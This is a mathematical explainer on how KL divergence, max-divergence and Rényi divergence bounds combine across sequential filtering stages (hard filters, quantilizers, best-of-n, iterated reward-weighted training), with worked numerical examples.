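# How divergence bounds add up across sequential and adaptive filtering stages

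## What does one filtering stage cost, and how is the cost measured?

A filtering pipeline draws candidates at random from a source and selects among them in one or more rounds. The source may be a language model that writes answers to a question, a program that proposes molecules, or a statistical record of how people usually act. Each round may use a rule to reject some candidates or a score to pick the best of a batch. Selection makes some outcomes more likely than they were at the source and others less likely, and it may eliminate some entirely.

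Information theory has several measures of how far a pipeline moves its output from the source, and people who build or study such pipelines use them to limit the total change. If people understand the source well and the output stays close to it, much of what they know about the source still holds for the output. Most real pipelines have more than one round of selection, though, and designers usually know a bound on the change for each round separately. This report is about whether they can add those bounds, which first requires a clear account of a single round.

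The *base distribution*, P0, is the distribution of candidates before any selection. A *filtering stage* is a step that selects among candidates and so changes their distribution.

### The log-ratio, and two ways to summarize it

Take one possible outcome x. It has probability P0(x) before selection and P(x) afterwards. Its *log-ratio* is

log( P(x) / P0(x) ).

The log-ratio is positive if selection made x more likely and negative if selection made x less likely. With natural logarithms, its unit is the *nat*, and one bit is about 0.693 nats. The log-ratio depends only on the factor by which the probability changes, so a rise from 1% to 10% and a rise from one in a million to ten in a million both give log 10, or about 2.303 nats. Differential privacy, a mathematical standard for protecting individuals whose data go into a statistical analysis, uses the same quantity. Bun and Steinke (2016)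 call it the "privacy loss" in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*.

Every outcome has its own log-ratio, so a single cost figure has to summarize many of them. *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) is the average log-ratio, taken over the distribution after selection:

KL(P‖P0) = Σ P(x) · log( P(x) / P0(x) ).

*Max-divergence* is the largest log-ratio over all outcomes. If it equals c, the filtering stage makes no outcome more than e^c times as likely as it was before.

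If someone tosses a fair coin twice and reports heads when either toss came up heads, the report is heads with probability 3/4 and tails with probability 1/4, instead of 1/2 each. The log-ratio is log 1.5 = 0.405 for heads and log 0.5 = −0.693 for tails. The KL divergence is 0.75 × 0.405 − 0.25 × 0.693 = 0.131 nats, and the max-divergence is the larger log-ratio, 0.405 nats.

*Rényi divergence* is a family of divergences indexed by an order α. It equals KL divergence at α = 1 and max-divergence at infinite α, and it gives large log-ratios more weight as α grows. For other orders, the formula is 1/(α−1) · log Σ P(x)^α · P0(x)^(1−α). For the coin, order 2 gives 0.223 nats, which is between the KL divergence and the max-divergence. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) shows that the divergence never decreases as α increases, so any bound on max-divergence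 is also a bound on KL divergence.

A divergence bound means little unless we know which divergence it refers to, because a small KL divergence does not guarantee a small max-divergence. Suppose selection raises one outcome's probability from one in a million to one in a hundred and shrinks all the others in proportion. The max-divergence is log 10,000, about 9.2 nats. The KL divergence is only about 0.08 nats, because KL averages the log ratio over the selected distribution, which gives that outcome a weight of 1%.

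The direction of the comparison also matters. These divergences compare the distribution after selection, P, with the distribution before it, P0. Selection passes on only what the source produced, so the denominator P0(x) is never zero where P(x) is positive. The reverse divergence can be infinite, because a filter that removes an outcome makes the denominator P(x) zero.

### Hard filters and quantilizers

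A *hard filter* keeps exactly the candidates in a fixed set A and discards the rest. Let p be the fraction of the base distribution that lies in A. Filtering divides each surviving outcome's probability by p so that the survivors' probabilities add up to one, which gives every survivor the same log-ratio, log(1/p). KL divergence is the average of this log-ratio and max-divergence is its maximum, so both equal log(1/p). Van Erven and Harremoës give this as their first example and note that the value is the same at every Rényi order. The divergence is 0.693 nats for a filter that passes half of all candidates, 2.303 for one that passes a tenth, and 6.908 for one that passes a thousandth.

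OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* explains the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. It treats KL divergence as the amount of optimization that a selection procedure has applied, and it uses the same case as its example, drawing samples until one falls in a chosen subset. The KL divergence is then the negative log of the subset's probability.

A *quantilizer* is a hard filter whose set A comes from a ranking. Jessica Taylor proposed it in 2015, while she was a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), as a milder alternative to a system that always takes the action with the highest score. The quantilizer ranks possible actions by score and then chooses at random from the top fraction q of the base distribution, which might for instance describe how likely a human is to take each action. Its cost is log(1/q). Taylor's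 own guarantee is about harm and follows from the same ratio: according to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), relying on a 0.1-quantilizer has an expected cost of at most 10 times that of relying on the base distribution, and for a 0.01-quantilizer the factor is 100. ("Cost" there means damage, in whatever units the operators use. Everywhere else here it means divergence.)

The top fraction q may include only part of an action's probability. In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) therefore defines quantilization so that actions above the threshold have their probability divided by q, and the action on the threshold receives the remaining probability. Suppose three actions have base probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, from worst score to best, and q is 0.4. The best action goes from 0.2 to 0.5. The middle action is on the threshold and receives the remaining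 0.5, and the worst receives nothing. The log-ratios for the best and middle actions are 0.916 and 0.511, so the max-divergence is log(1/0.4) = 0.916, while the KL divergence is 0.714. Carey proves that no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before, so log(1/q) still bounds both measures. When there are many actions, each with small probability, the difference between the KL divergence and log(1/q) is negligible.

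### Best-of-n

A *best-of-n* stage draws n candidates independently and passes on the one with the highest score. It is probably the most common filtering stage in work on language models, where a second model often supplies the score. It has no fixed threshold, so a mediocre candidate can get through if the other n − 1 are worse. This makes the divergence a little harder to calculate.

The trick is to forget the candidates themselves and follow their ranks. Give each candidate a rank u between 0 and 1, namely the fraction of the base distribution that scores below it. If scores are continuous, so that ties never happen, the rank of a single random candidate is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, with density 1 everywhere. The best of n candidates has rank at most u only if all n of them do, which happens with probability u^n. Differentiating gives the density of the winner's rank:

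n · u^(n−1).

Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, use exactly this density in an example of theirs. Since the density before selection is 1, the log-ratio at rank u is

log n + (n−1) · log u.

Both costs come straight out of that line. The logarithm of u is never positive, so the log-ratio is largest at u = 1, where it equals log n. That is the max-divergence. For the KL divergence, average the log-ratio over the winner's rank. The integral of n · u^(n−1) · log u from 0 to 1 is −1/n, so the average is

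log n − (n−1)/n.

For n = 10, the maximum log-ratio is 2.303 nats and the KL divergence is 1.403 nats. The log-ratio is zero at a rank of about 0.774, so best-of-10 makes every candidate below roughly the 77th percentile less likely than it was before selection.

Best-of-10 and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 both have a max-divergence of log 10, but the quantilizer's KL divergence is 2.303 nats and that of best-of-10 is 0.9 nats lower. The quantilizer always returns something from the top tenth, whereas best-of-10 does so only about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9^10). The rest of the time it returns a lower-ranked output, which lowers the average log-ratio. As n grows, the difference between log n and the KL divergence of best-of-n approaches one nat.

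The KL divergence of best-of-n rises slowly as n grows. OpenAI's explainer reports that in tasks such as summarization, reinforcement learning (training the model itself to score well) typically reached a KL divergence of about 10 nats before further optimization of the stand-in score began to hurt the true objective. Best-of-n would need an n of around 60,000 to reach 10 nats.

### An exact formula that was only a bound

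The KL divergence of best-of-n is at most log n − (n−1)/n. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) showed this and disproved the claim, repeated for several years in papers on language models, that the two are equal. The derivation above depends on continuous scores. OpenAI's explainer stated a similar condition, that the distribution has no point masses (single outcomes with positive probability). Language models don't meet this condition because they produce text from a finite vocabulary, so each possible answer is a point mass.

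Their counterexample is again a coin. A model outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, and 1 has the higher score. Best-of-n returns 0 only if all n draws are 0, which has probability 1/2^n. The true KL divergence is log 2 minus the entropy of a coin with that bias. It can never exceed log 2, the value it would reach if the output were certain to be 1, whereas the formula grows without limit as n increases.

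| n | log n | log n − (n−1)/n | True KL divergence for the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.693 | 0.193 | 0.131 |
| 10 | 2.303 | 1.403 | 0.685 |
| 100 | 4.605 | 3.615 | 0.693 |
| 1,000 | 6.908 | 5.909 | 0.693 |

The formula's error depends on how concentrated the base distribution is. Beirami and colleagues prove that if no single output has probability above δ, the formula overshoots by at most 2n(n−1)δ. For best-of-10 over long answers, each with a probability below one in a million, the error is less than 0.0002 nats, so it was harmless to treat the formula as exact, as earlier work did. For a model that answers yes or no, or picks a letter in a multiple-choice test, the formula can be off by several nats.

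They also give a sharper bound that uses the base probability of the single best output. For the coin at n = 10, it gives 0.687 nats, compared with a true value of 0.685. As n grows, best-of-n approaches a hard filter that keeps only the best output, and the bound levels off at that filter's divergence.

The other bound, log n on the log-ratio, still holds when the base distribution has point masses. Let F be the fraction of the base distribution that scores at or below a given output, and F⁻ the fraction that scores strictly below it. The output wins with probability F^n − (F⁻)^n, and its base probability is F − F⁻. The ratio of the two is a sum of n terms, each a product of powers of F and F⁻. *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds its method on this sum. No term can exceed 1, so the ratio is at most n and the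 log-ratio at most log n. For the winning side of the coin at n = 10, the ten terms 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … add up to 1.998, and the log-ratio is 0.692.

### Losing information never raises the cost

The coin stays below the formula because of the *data processing inequality*. If outcomes from two distributions go through the same procedure, the divergence between the results is never larger than the divergence between the original distributions. The procedure may discard details, merge outcomes, transform them or add noise. Van Erven and Harremoës state the inequality for every Rényi order from zero to infinity, so it covers both KL divergence and max-divergence.

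Merging outcomes cannot increase either max-divergence or KL divergence. For max-divergence, if P(x) is at most c · P0(x) for every outcome x, then adding these inequalities over any group of outcomes shows that the group's probability under P is at most c times its probability under P0. For KL divergence, merging outcomes replaces their separate ratios P(x)/P0(x) with their average, weighted by P0. Because t · log t is convex, the merged outcome contributes no more to the divergence than the separate outcomes did.

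A computer can simulate the coin by drawing a number u uniformly between 0 and 1 and printing 1 if u is above one half. Best-of-10 on u has a KL divergence of 1.403 nats from the original distribution. Keeping only which half u fell in cannot increase the divergence, so the coin's is at most 1.403 nats, and its actual value is 0.685. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, proves the general bound the same way, but starts from exponential random variables instead of uniform ones. The bound holds even if several answers share a score, provided a random procedure that depends only on the score can recover the distribution of answers. It is an equality if scores are continuous and each answer has a different score. Mroueh's method also bounds the Rényi divergences of orders between KL divergence and max-divergence. For best-of-10, the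 bound is log(100/19), or 1.661 nats, at order 2 and rises towards log 10 as the order grows.

The inequality also gives a lower bound. Suppose a procedure of any kind guarantees that its output lies in a set A with base probability p. If we record only whether the output lies in A, the probability of "yes" goes from p to 1, and the divergence of that yes-or-no answer is log(1/p). The divergence of the full procedure is therefore at least log(1/p). A hard filter has exactly this divergence, so it makes the guarantee with the smallest divergence possible.

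### Bounds from the procedure alone

Computing a KL divergence directly requires the probability of each output before and after selection, and often neither is available. Schweisthal and colleagues describe the usual situation, in which a company can reach a language model only through a paid interface that returns finished answers without their probabilities. Even someone who owns the model and can look up P0(x) for any given answer cannot compute its probability after selection without knowing what share of all possible answers scores lower.

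Bounds such as log(1/q) and log n avoid the problem because they follow from the structure of the procedure, so the user needs to know only q or n and nothing about the distribution. The bound log n is especially robust because it holds for any selection rule. If a stage outputs one of n independent draws, it can output a given outcome only if at least one draw produced it, and the probability of that is at most n times the outcome's base probability. The log-ratio therefore cannot exceed log n, even if the scorer is biased or broken, or is a person choosing arbitrarily.

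This bound is loose, as the coin example shows, and recent work tries to tighten it without using output probabilities. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) analyses *soft best-of-n*, which draws n candidates and then picks one at random with probability proportional to e^(β · score). At β = 0 the pick is uniform and the stage adds no divergence. As β grows, the stage approaches ordinary best-of-n. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) shows how to bound the stage's KL divergence from the selection probabilities alone. For each batch, take log n minus the entropy of those probabilities, then average over many batches. If a batch of four candidates has selection probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, its contribution is 1.386 − 1.280, or about 0.11 nats, far below the log 4 bound. Phan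 and colleagues prove that the average is always at least the true KL divergence of the stage. They also prove that it exceeds the divergence the stage would approach with unlimited samples by less than log 2.

### Two layouts, and the naive sum

In a pipeline with several stages, each stage has a *stage cost*, which is the divergence of its output from its own input. A stage's input depends on the pipeline's layout.

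In *repeated filtering*, every stage selects among the same kind of complete candidate. When a firm hires, for example, it rejects applicants who lack a required qualification, gives the rest a written test, and interviews those who do well. The second stage starts from what the first one let through, so we measure its stage cost by comparing its output with the first stage's output, not with P0.

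In *part-by-part filtering*, each stage generates and selects the next part of one output. A cook planning a dinner might choose the best of ten starters, then the best of ten main courses to go with it, then the best of ten desserts, without ever comparing complete dinners. Beirami and colleagues discuss a version for language models called *blockwise* best-of-n, which generates a response one block of text at a time and selects among several versions of each block before moving on. They report that it generally reaches trade-offs between score and KL divergence similar to those of ordinary best-of-n, with an n ten times smaller.

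The *naive sum* is the sum of the separately stated divergence bounds of all stages. A hard filter that passes half of all candidates, followed by a best-of-10 stage, has a naive sum of 0.693 + 2.303 = 2.996 nats in max-divergence and 0.693 + 1.403 = 2.096 nats in KL divergence. Adding the stage bounds does not by itself show that the sum bounds the distance from P0 to the final output, and for KL divergence under repeated filtering the true total can be larger.

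## Why does max-divergence add across stages?

Max-divergence bounds add because probability ratios multiply. Suppose the first stage of a pipeline turns the base distribution P0 into P1, and the second stage turns P1 into P2. For any outcome x that survives both stages,

P2(x)/P0(x) = P2(x)/P1(x) · P1(x)/P0(x).

The intermediate probability P1(x) cancels. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so the log-ratio of x over the whole pipeline is the sum of its log-ratios at the two stages. Let c1 and c2 be the max-divergences of the stages. No outcome has a log-ratio above c1 at the first stage or above c2 at the second, so no outcome has a total above c1 + c2. With D∞ for max-divergence, this is

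D∞(P2‖P0) ≤ D∞(P2‖P1) + D∞(P1‖P0).

Mathematicians call this a *triangle inequality*, because one side of a triangle is never longer than the other two together. Each further stage adds one factor to the product and one term to the sum, so the bound holds for any number of stages. Physicists use the same inequality for quantum states, and *Infinite Dimensional Asymmetric Quantum Channel Discrimination* (2023) proves it in one step: if one state is at most 2^μ times a second, and the second is at most 2^η times a third, then the first is at most 2^(μ+η) times the third.

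The bound applies to sets of outcomes as well as single outcomes, because van Erven and Harremoës prove that max-divergence is also the logarithm of the largest ratio P(A)/P0(A) over all sets A. For the half-pass filter followed by best-of-10, the naive sum is 2.996 nats, or log 20. So if one in a million base candidates has a particular defect, at most 20 in a million pipeline outputs have it.

Rejection sampling lets us interpret the inequality in terms of numbers of draws. To sample from P using draws from P0, a sampler draws x from P0, accepts it with probability P(x)/(M · P0(x)), and repeats until it accepts a draw. The smallest possible M is e^D∞, the largest ratio P(x)/P0(x), because a smaller M would make some acceptance probabilities exceed 1. Awan and Rao (2021) explain in *Privacy-Aware Rejection Sampling* that each draw succeeds with probability 1/M, so the sampler needs M draws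 on average. Two samplers in series, from P0 to P1 and from P1 to P2, need M1 · M2 draws from P0 on average. A single sampler from P0 to P2 never needs more, because it can accept each x with the product of the two acceptance probabilities.

Most divergences have no triangle inequality. Fang, Fawzi and colleagues (2019), in *A chain rule for the quantum relative entropy*, point out that KL divergence lacks one, so this short proof does not work for it. For Rényi divergences of finite order α, Mironov (2017), in *Rényi Differential Privacy*, proves weaker triangle inequalities. In one, the second stage's max-divergence is multiplied by α/(α−1), which is 2 at order 2 and 1.1 at order 11. This factor approaches 1 as the order grows, which gives back the ordinary triangle inequality, and it grows without limit as the order falls towards 1, where Rényi divergence becomes KL divergence.

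### Outputs built part by part

In part-by-part filtering, an output with first part x1 and second part x2 has probability P(x1) · P(x2 given x1). The base probability splits the same way. The log-ratio of the complete output is therefore

log( P(x1)/P0(x1) ) + log( P(x2 given x1)/P0(x2 given x1) ).

If the first term is never above c1, and the second is never above c2 whatever the first part was, the total is at most c1 + c2.

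Bun and Steinke prove this bound and a corresponding lower bound for every Rényi order from KL divergence to max-divergence. The lower bound is the first part's divergence plus the smallest divergence the second stage has after any first part. If the second stage has the same divergence after every first part, the two bounds are equal, so the total is exactly the sum of the two divergences.

The cook who picks the best of ten dishes for each of three courses is such a case, if scores are continuous. Each stage has a max-divergence of log 10 regardless of the courses already chosen, so the complete dinner has a max-divergence of exactly 3 · log 10, or 6.908 nats. Selection makes the most favoured dinners 1,000 times as likely. Choosing the best of 1,000 complete dinners has the same max-divergence, but the cook would have to think up 3,000 dishes instead of 30.

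### When the sum is exact

The sum equals the pipeline's true max-divergence if some outcome reaches the largest ratio at every stage. The log-ratios of that outcome then add up to the full sum. If every outcome falls short at one stage or another, the true max-divergence is smaller. (When there are infinitely many outcomes, it is enough that some come arbitrarily close to the largest ratio at all stages at once.)

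When two best-of-2 stages use the same continuous score and the second draws its two candidates from the first stage's winners, together they are equivalent to a single best-of-4. If ranks are scaled from 0 to 1, with 1 the highest, the first stage's winner has rank at most u with probability u², so the second stage's winner has rank at most u with probability u⁴. The density of the final rank is 4u³, which is largest at u = 1, where it equals 4. Each stage doubles the probability of the top-ranked candidates, so the true max-divergence is log 4 ≈ 1.386 nats, which is exactly log 2 + log 2.

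This example also shows that no theorem can replace the sum with a smaller bound based only on the max-divergence of each stage. Both stages here have a max-divergence of log 2, and the pipeline reaches log 4, so any bound below log 4 would be wrong.

Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, makes the corresponding argument for differential privacy. An analyst publishes k statistics about a group of people and adds independent random noise to each one to hide any individual's contribution. The worst-case privacy losses of the k statistics add up, and Steinke gives outputs whose total loss equals that sum. In his example, such an output requires all k noise terms to be positive, which has probability 1/2^k, or about one in a thousand for ten statistics.

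### Hard filters always add exactly

Because a hard filter gives every survivor the same log-ratio, a candidate that survives two of them has reached the largest ratio at both, and the condition for exactness holds automatically as long as anything survives. The same result follows from the definition of conditional probability. If E1 and E2 are the events that a candidate passes the first and the second filter, then

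P(E1 and E2) = P(E1) · P(E2 given E1),

and taking negative logarithms gives the total cost on the left and the sum of the stage costs on the right.

Suppose a firm has 1,000 applicants, of whom 400 hold the required qualification, 80 would pass the written test, and 40 meet both conditions. If the firm checks qualifications first, the pass rates are 40% and then 10%, and the max-divergences add up to 0.916 + 2.303 = 3.219 nats. If it gives the test first, the pass rates are 8% and then 50%, and the max-divergences add up to 2.526 + 0.693 = 3.219 nats. The order changes how much each stage contributes but not the total, which is log(1000/40).

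Two hard filters in a row are equivalent to one hard filter that keeps only the candidates that pass both. Since a hard filter has the same divergence at every Rényi order, the divergences of successive hard filters add exactly in KL as well as in max-divergence, even though KL bounds in general do not add.

The sum is also exact when a hard filter comes first and a stage of any other kind follows. All candidates that reach the second stage have the same log-ratio so far, so the outcome with the largest ratio at that stage also has the largest ratio overall. The bound of log 20 for the half-pass filter followed by best-of-10 is therefore exact if scores are continuous.

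### Pass rates have to come from the survivors

The factor P(E2 given E1) is the second filter's pass rate among candidates that passed the first. A common error is to replace it with P(E2), the second filter's pass rate among base candidates. This is an easy mistake because teams often develop and test filters separately, each on a fresh sample from the source.

Imagine 100,000 base candidates and two filters, each of which would pass 10,000 of them on its own. Adding the max-divergences at those pass rates gives 2.303 + 2.303 = 4.605 nats, but the true total depends on how many candidates pass both filters.

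| Candidates that pass both | Second filter's pass rate among survivors | Second stage's true cost | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100% | 0 | 2.303 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 2.303 | 4.605 |
| 100 | 1% | 4.605 | 6.908 |

In the first row, the two filters apply the same criterion under different names, so the second removes nothing and the naive sum is twice the true divergence. In the middle row, the criteria are statistically independent and the naive sum is correct. The last row could arise if one filter keeps the shortest tenth of all answers and the other keeps the most thorough tenth, since few answers are both. This case is dangerous because someone who relied on the naive sum would believe that no answer had become more than 100 times as likely as before, when every surviving answer had become 1,000 times as likely.

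The shortfall has no upper limit. If only one of the 100,000 candidates passes both filters, the total is 11.5 nats, but the naive sum is still 4.605. The triangle inequality still holds because it adds the divergence of each stage's output from that stage's own input. The naive sum instead uses the second filter's base pass rate, which gives the divergence that filter would produce if it came first.

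Adding max-divergences computed from base pass rates can understate the total only slightly when both filters reject very little. If each filter rejects 5% of base candidates, together they reject at most 10%, however their criteria interact. The total max-divergence is then at most log(1/0.9) = 0.105 nats, compared with 0.103 from adding the two separate values.

A safer method is to count the candidates entering and leaving each stage of the running pipeline. In a pipeline of only hard filters, the intermediate counts cancel, so the total is log(candidates in / candidates out). Best-of-n stages don't have this problem, because their bound of log n doesn't depend on what earlier stages pass on.

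### Stages that work against each other

The sum can far exceed the actual max-divergence when stages favour different outcomes. For example, a best-of-2 stage on some score might be followed by a best-of-2 stage on the reversed score. The second stage draws two winners from the first and keeps the one with the lower score.

After the first stage, the rank has density 2u, and a winner has rank at most u with probability u². The final output has rank above u only if both winners do, which has probability (1 − u²)². Differentiating gives the density of the final rank:

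4u(1 − u²).

This is the product of the first stage's ratio, 2u, and the second stage's ratio, 2(1 − u²). Each ratio can reach 2, but at opposite ends of the ranking.

| Rank u in the base distribution | First ratio, 2u | Second ratio, 2(1 − u²) | Combined ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.98 | 0.396 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.577 | 1.155 | 1.333 | 1.540 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.38 | 0.684 |
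| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The combined ratio is largest where its derivative, 4 − 12u², equals zero, at u = 1/√3, or about 0.577. The ratio there is 1.540, so the true max-divergence is 0.43 nats, less than a third of the sum, 1.39. The pair's KL divergence is 0.136 nats. The pipeline favours candidates a little above the middle of the ranking and suppresses both extremes. It uses four base candidates for each output, although a rejection sampler given the final distribution could produce each output from 1.54 draws on average.

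The gap can be much wider, and it can depend on the order of the stages even when the output does not. Suppose a designer who distrusts very high scores adds a filter that removes every candidate scoring above the base median. If the filter comes first and best-of-10 second, the stage max-divergences are log 2 and log 10, and their sum, 2.996 nats, is exact. If best-of-10 comes first, its winner falls below the median only when all ten draws do. The filter then passes only one winner in 1,024, so its max-divergence is 6.931 nats and the sum rises to 9.234 nats. The final distribution in both cases is the best of ten draws that all lie below the median, so the true max-divergence is still 2.996 nats.

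The two sums differ because the pipelines use different numbers of candidates. Each output takes an average of 20 base draws with the filter first and 10,240 with the filter last. For any sequence of hard filters and best-of-n stages with fixed rules, adding log(1/p) for each filter and log n for each best-of-n stage gives the logarithm of the average number of base draws per output, provided that each p is the pass rate among the candidates that reach that filter.

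## Does KL divergence add when the same candidates are filtered again?

KL divergence does not, in general, add when the same candidates are filtered again. The divergence of the whole pipeline can be larger or smaller than the sum of its stages' divergences, even if each stage is measured correctly from its own input to its own output.

For each single outcome, the log-ratios of the stages still add up to the log-ratio of the pipeline. KL divergence averages those log-ratios, and the averaging causes the trouble. If we average the log-ratio of a two-stage pipeline over its final distribution P2, we get

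KL(P2‖P0) = KL(P2‖P1) + Σ P2(x) · log( P1(x)/P0(x) ).

The term KL(P2‖P1) is the second stage's KL divergence. The sum after it averages the first stage's log-ratio over P2, the distribution after both stages, whereas the first stage's own KL divergence averages it over P1. The two averages differ if the second stage favours candidates whose first-stage log-ratio was unusually high or low.

The coin from earlier is the smallest example. Reporting the better of two tosses raised the probability of heads from 1/2 to 3/4. Taking two such reports and announcing heads if either was heads raises it to 15/16. The KL divergences of the two steps are 0.131 and 0.123 nats, which add to about 0.25, but the KL divergence of going directly from 1/2 to 15/16 is 0.46 nats. The difference arises because the two calculations average the first step's log-ratio with different weights. The log-ratio is 0.405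 for heads and −0.693 for tails, so its average is 0.131 when heads has weight 3/4 and 0.337 when heads has weight 15/16.

The amount by which the total exceeds the sum is

Σ ( P2(x) − P1(x) ) · log( P1(x)/P0(x) ).

This term is the covariance between the second stage's ratio, P2/P1, and the first stage's log-ratio, taken over the candidates that the first stage passes on. It is positive if both stages favour the same candidates, zero if their preferences are unrelated, and negative if the second stage tends to undo the first. *Complexity of Non-Log-Concave Sampling in Fisher Information* (Chewi and Wibisono, 2026) splits a KL divergence in the same way, into two stage divergences and a correction, to find how much a small error in the last step of a sampling algorithm can add to the divergence.

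### Best-of-2, applied twice

With continuous scores, the output of a best-of-2 stage has a KL divergence of log 2 − 1/2 = 0.193 nats from its input, whatever that input is. Simply adding the divergences of two such stages gives 0.386 nats, but the true total depends on how the two scores are related.

Let u be a candidate's rank on the first score, from 0 to 1. The first stage's log-ratio is log 2 + log u, so only the average of log u can change. This average is −1/2 among the first stage's winners.

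If the second stage uses the same score, the final rank has density 4u³ and the average of log u rises to −1/4. If it uses a score that is independent of the first in the base distribution, the distribution of ranks on the first score doesn't change, and the average stays at −1/2. If it uses the reversed score, the final rank has the density 4u(1 − u²) from the earlier example, and the average falls to −3/4.

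| Second stage's score | Average of log u at the end | First stage's log-ratio, averaged over P2 | Total KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | −0.25 | 0.443 | 0.636 |
| Independent | −0.50 | 0.193 | 0.386 |
| Reversed | −0.75 | −0.057 | 0.136 |

The naive sum is right only in the middle row. In the last row, the first stage's contribution is negative because the average of log u is below −log 2 (about −0.693), the value at which the first stage's log-ratio is zero.

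The first row is a best-of-4 in disguise, and the same reasoning works for other sizes. A best-of-n stage followed by a best-of-m stage on the same score is a best-of-nm. Its KL divergence is log(nm) − 1 + 1/(nm), while the stage divergences add up to log(nm) − 2 + 1/n + 1/m. Subtracting gives the excess:

(1 − 1/n)(1 − 1/m).

Applying best-of-10 twice gives a true total of 3.615 nats, which is 0.81 more than the naive sum of 2.805. With two stages, the excess is always less than one nat, which might seem tolerable.

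The gap between the summed divergence and the true divergence grows with more stages. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) trains a language model to imitate the best-of-n output of a reference model, so that a single draw is about as good as the best of n. The paper notes that a large n makes this hard, partly because sampling from the best-of-n distribution takes too much compute. Its iterative version keeps n small, for example 2, and periodically replaces the reference with the model trained so far. If each imitation were perfect, ten rounds of best-of-2 would be equivalent to best-of-1,024. Each round would have a KL divergence of 0.193 nats from the one before, which adds up to 1.93 nats over ten rounds, but the final model's divergence from the original reference would be 5.93 nats.

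### When the total grows with the square of the number of stages

Reinforcement learning can do worse than best-of-n here. Sessa and colleagues recall a standard result about training a model to maximize its score minus β times its KL divergence from a reference model. The optimal model multiplies each answer's reference probability by e^(score/β), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

Suppose a developer repeats this in rounds with β = 1, using each round's result as the reference for the next, and that scores under the base distribution are normally distributed with standard deviation 1. Multiplying by e^score shifts the bell curve up by 1 without changing its shape. The KL divergence between two such curves is half the squared distance between their means, so each round's result has a KL divergence of 0.5 nats from its reference.

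After ten rounds the mean has moved by 10, so the KL divergence from the base distribution is 10²/2 = 50 nats, while the per-round divergences sum to only 5 nats. With k rounds, the actual divergence is k times the sum. A penalty that keeps each round close to the previous one therefore limits the distance from the original model much less than you would expect from adding the per-round divergences.

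### A rare set of outcomes

The sum can fail much worse than this with only two stages. Let S be a set of outcomes with base probability e^(−100), or about 4 in 10^44. A particular paragraph of text can easily be that improbable. The first stage raises the probability of S to 0.01 and scales down the probabilities of all other outcomes proportionally. The second stage is a hard filter that keeps only outcomes in S.

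The first stage's KL divergence needs only the probabilities of S and of its complement. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) uses the same two-outcome formula as a lower bound on how far selection with a perfect checker moves a model that solves mathematics problems. Here the formula is exact, because the stage changes all outcomes within S by one factor and all outcomes outside it by another:

0.01 · log(0.01/e^(−100)) + 0.99 · log(0.99/(1 − e^(−100))) = 0.954 − 0.010 = 0.944.

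The hard filter passes 1% of what reaches it, so its KL divergence is log 100 = 4.605 nats. Adding the stages' divergences gives 5.55 nats, but the true total is exactly 100 nats. Every output now lies in S, and 100 nats, or log(1/e^(−100)), is the minimum divergence for any procedure that guarantees this.

After the first stage, outcomes in S have a log-ratio of 95.4 but make up only 1% of the output, so they contribute less than one nat to the average log-ratio. The second filter makes them 100 times as common, so they then contribute the full 95.4. Max-divergence already includes the full 95.4 after the first stage because it doesn't weight outcomes by their probability, and its sum of 95.4 + 4.6 is exact.

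Anyone who trusted the sum of 5.55 would conclude that S had a base probability of at least 0.4%. The same thing happens with the less extreme numbers from the first section. If the first stage raises a set's probability from one in a million to one in a hundred, and a filter then keeps only that set, the stage divergences are 0.08 and 4.61 nats, but the divergence of the final distribution from the base is 13.8 nats.

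A best-of-n stage would need more than 10^41 draws to serve as the first stage in the extreme case, because selecting from n draws gives a log-ratio of at most log n. Fine-tuning has no such limit, so if a developer reports that it moved a model by 0.94 nats, a small fraction of the outputs may still be ones that the original model would practically never have produced, and a later filter may select just those.

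The total KL divergence can be arbitrarily large even if each stage's is small. Let S have base probability e^(−10,000), and suppose the first stage raises it to 0.0001 and the second raises it to 0.15. Each stage then has a KL divergence just below 1 nat, but the whole pipeline has about 1,500 nats. A rarer S can make the total larger still, without limit, while each stage stays below 1 nat, so no formula that uses only the stages' KL divergences can bound the total.

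### KL for the last stage, max-divergence for the rest

One repair follows directly from the identity at the start. The troublesome term is an average of the first stage's log-ratio, and an average cannot exceed the maximum, whichever distribution supplies the weights. Therefore

KL(P2‖P0) ≤ KL(P2‖P1) + D∞(P1‖P0).

For a longer pipeline, the total KL divergence is at most the KL divergence of the last stage plus the sum of the max-divergences of all earlier stages. The earlier terms can be summed because max-divergence satisfies the triangle inequality. Mironov proves the same rule for Rényi divergences of every order above 1, with the last stage measured at that order and the earlier one at infinite order. The KL version is the limit of this rule as the order falls to 1.

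| Pipeline | Naive KL sum | True KL divergence | Mixed rule | Max-divergence sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-2 twice, same score | 0.386 | 0.636 | 0.886 | 1.386 |
| Best-of-10 twice, same score | 2.805 | 3.615 | 3.705 | 4.605 |
| Best-of-2 ten times, same score | 1.931 | 5.932 | 6.431 | 6.931 |
| Rare set | 5.55 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

KL divergence and max-divergence cannot swap roles. Using KL divergence for the first stage and max-divergence for the last would give 5.55 nats for the rare set, because the last stage in that case is a hard filter, for which the two measures are equal.

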